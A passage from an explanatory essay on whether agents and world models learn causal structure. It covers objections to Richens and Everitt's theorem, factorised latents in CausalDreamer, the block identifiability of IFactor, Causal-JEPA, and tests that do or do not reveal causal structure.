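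*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a commentary on Richens and Everitt's paper, also argues that the term "world model" is misleading, because the theorem concerns an agent's behaviour and not its internal structure. The variables in the recovered graph are the ones the researcher chose to ask about. A researcher could ask a doctor about diet and life expectancy, or about sodium and blood pressure, and recover a different graph each time, but either graph may not match how the doctor thinks. The commentary compares this with recovering a utility function from someone's bets, which doesn't show that the person calculates utilities.

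This objection is correct, and it matters more for judging latents than for judging agents. A researcher can use the recovered graph to check whether an agent's choices reflect the right causes, but has to examine the latent itself, for instance by editing it, to find out whether it represents those causes.

Another objection in the commentary is that the theorem assumes the agent is given a description of each change, while real agents have to detect changes through their senses. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that this is unnatural, but argued that detecting a change is strictly harder than being told about it, so any agent that copes using its senses alone must know at least as much. The reply is sound, but it doesn't make it any easier to find an actual agent with the required competence.

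### Why separated latents need extra assumptions

Some designers try to build causal structure into the latent by dividing it into parts, a design known as a factorised latent. Kim describes versions with one part for each object:

$$z_t=(z_t^1,z_t^2,\dots,z_t^n).$$

Kim distinguishes this from a causal model, which must also represent how a change to one part affects the others. A latent could have a separate part for each of the two lights and still misrepresent how changing one affects the other.

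Good prediction or control doesn't even imply that the latent represents the two lights separately, since a rotated latent that mixes them could support prediction and control equally well. To favor the separated version, designers have to add an assumption or a training signal that distinguishes it from the mixed one.

In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) added two such constraints to a world model built like Dreamer 4. They kept its image encoder fixed and trained new networks to convert each latent into four groups, according to whether the content is controllable and whether it matters for reward. Only the two "controllable" groups receive the action as an input. A reward predictor reads only the two "reward-relevant" groups, and the original latent must be recoverable from all four together. Jha and colleagues then trained the dynamics model further to predict the new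 latent, and used it for planning. In the table, a score of 0 matches random actions and a score of 1 matches an expert.

| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks from the training data | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Six altered versions of those tasks | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| Four new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the gain on the first ten tasks, since the original model scored 0.167 after the same amount of further training. That score comes from half as many test episodes. Among the altered tasks, CausalDreamer did better when the background or an object changed and worse in all three tasks where the maze layout changed. Jha and colleagues ran 20 seeds per task, with one episode per seed, and report no significance tests, so the small average gains are uncertain.

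The separation was also tested directly by rendering the same episodes of two tasks with different backgrounds and measuring which parts of the latent changed. In CausalDreamer, 79% and 74% of the change fell in the groups meant for content irrelevant to reward, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding halves of the original latent. This is good evidence that the reward signal moved much of the background out of the reward-relevant groups, at least in these two tasks.

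The evidence about controllability is much weaker. Jha and colleagues did not test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions, and no training signal requires them to. All four groups are computed from the whole image, which already shows the result of the latest action, so a robot arm's new position could be encoded in an "uncontrollable" group. Every group also has access to the action when the dynamics model predicts the next latent. The group names therefore describe what the designers intended, and a higher planning score doesn't show that the groups work that way.

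Stronger assumptions can guarantee a separation. Jha and colleagues cite IFactor, an earlier system with the same four categories, whose designers proved that its groups are identifiable in blocks. This means that, under the proof's assumptions, the data determine which information belongs in which group but not how that information is arranged within each group. Even a perfect separation would not resolve the case of the two lights. Both respond to the button, so both are controllable, and if the reward depends on both, they belong to the same group.

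Another approach hides one object during training and has the model infer it from the others. Jha and colleagues report that Causal-JEPA, which is trained this way, reached 88.67% success on Push-T, compared with 60.67% for an object-based model trained without hiding. But hiding an object from a model is different from holding it fixed in the world. If one of two lights drives the other, a model can infer the first from the second equally well whichever one is the driver.

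The benefit of a correct causal graph also depends on the test. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models that receive such a graph with models that don't. When the models could observe everything, those without a graph did as well in unfamiliar conditions as those with one. The graph helped when part of the state was hidden or the layout of the environment changed. It made little difference when only the agents' policies changed, so a test that varies only those policies could easily fail to show whether a model has the right causal structure.
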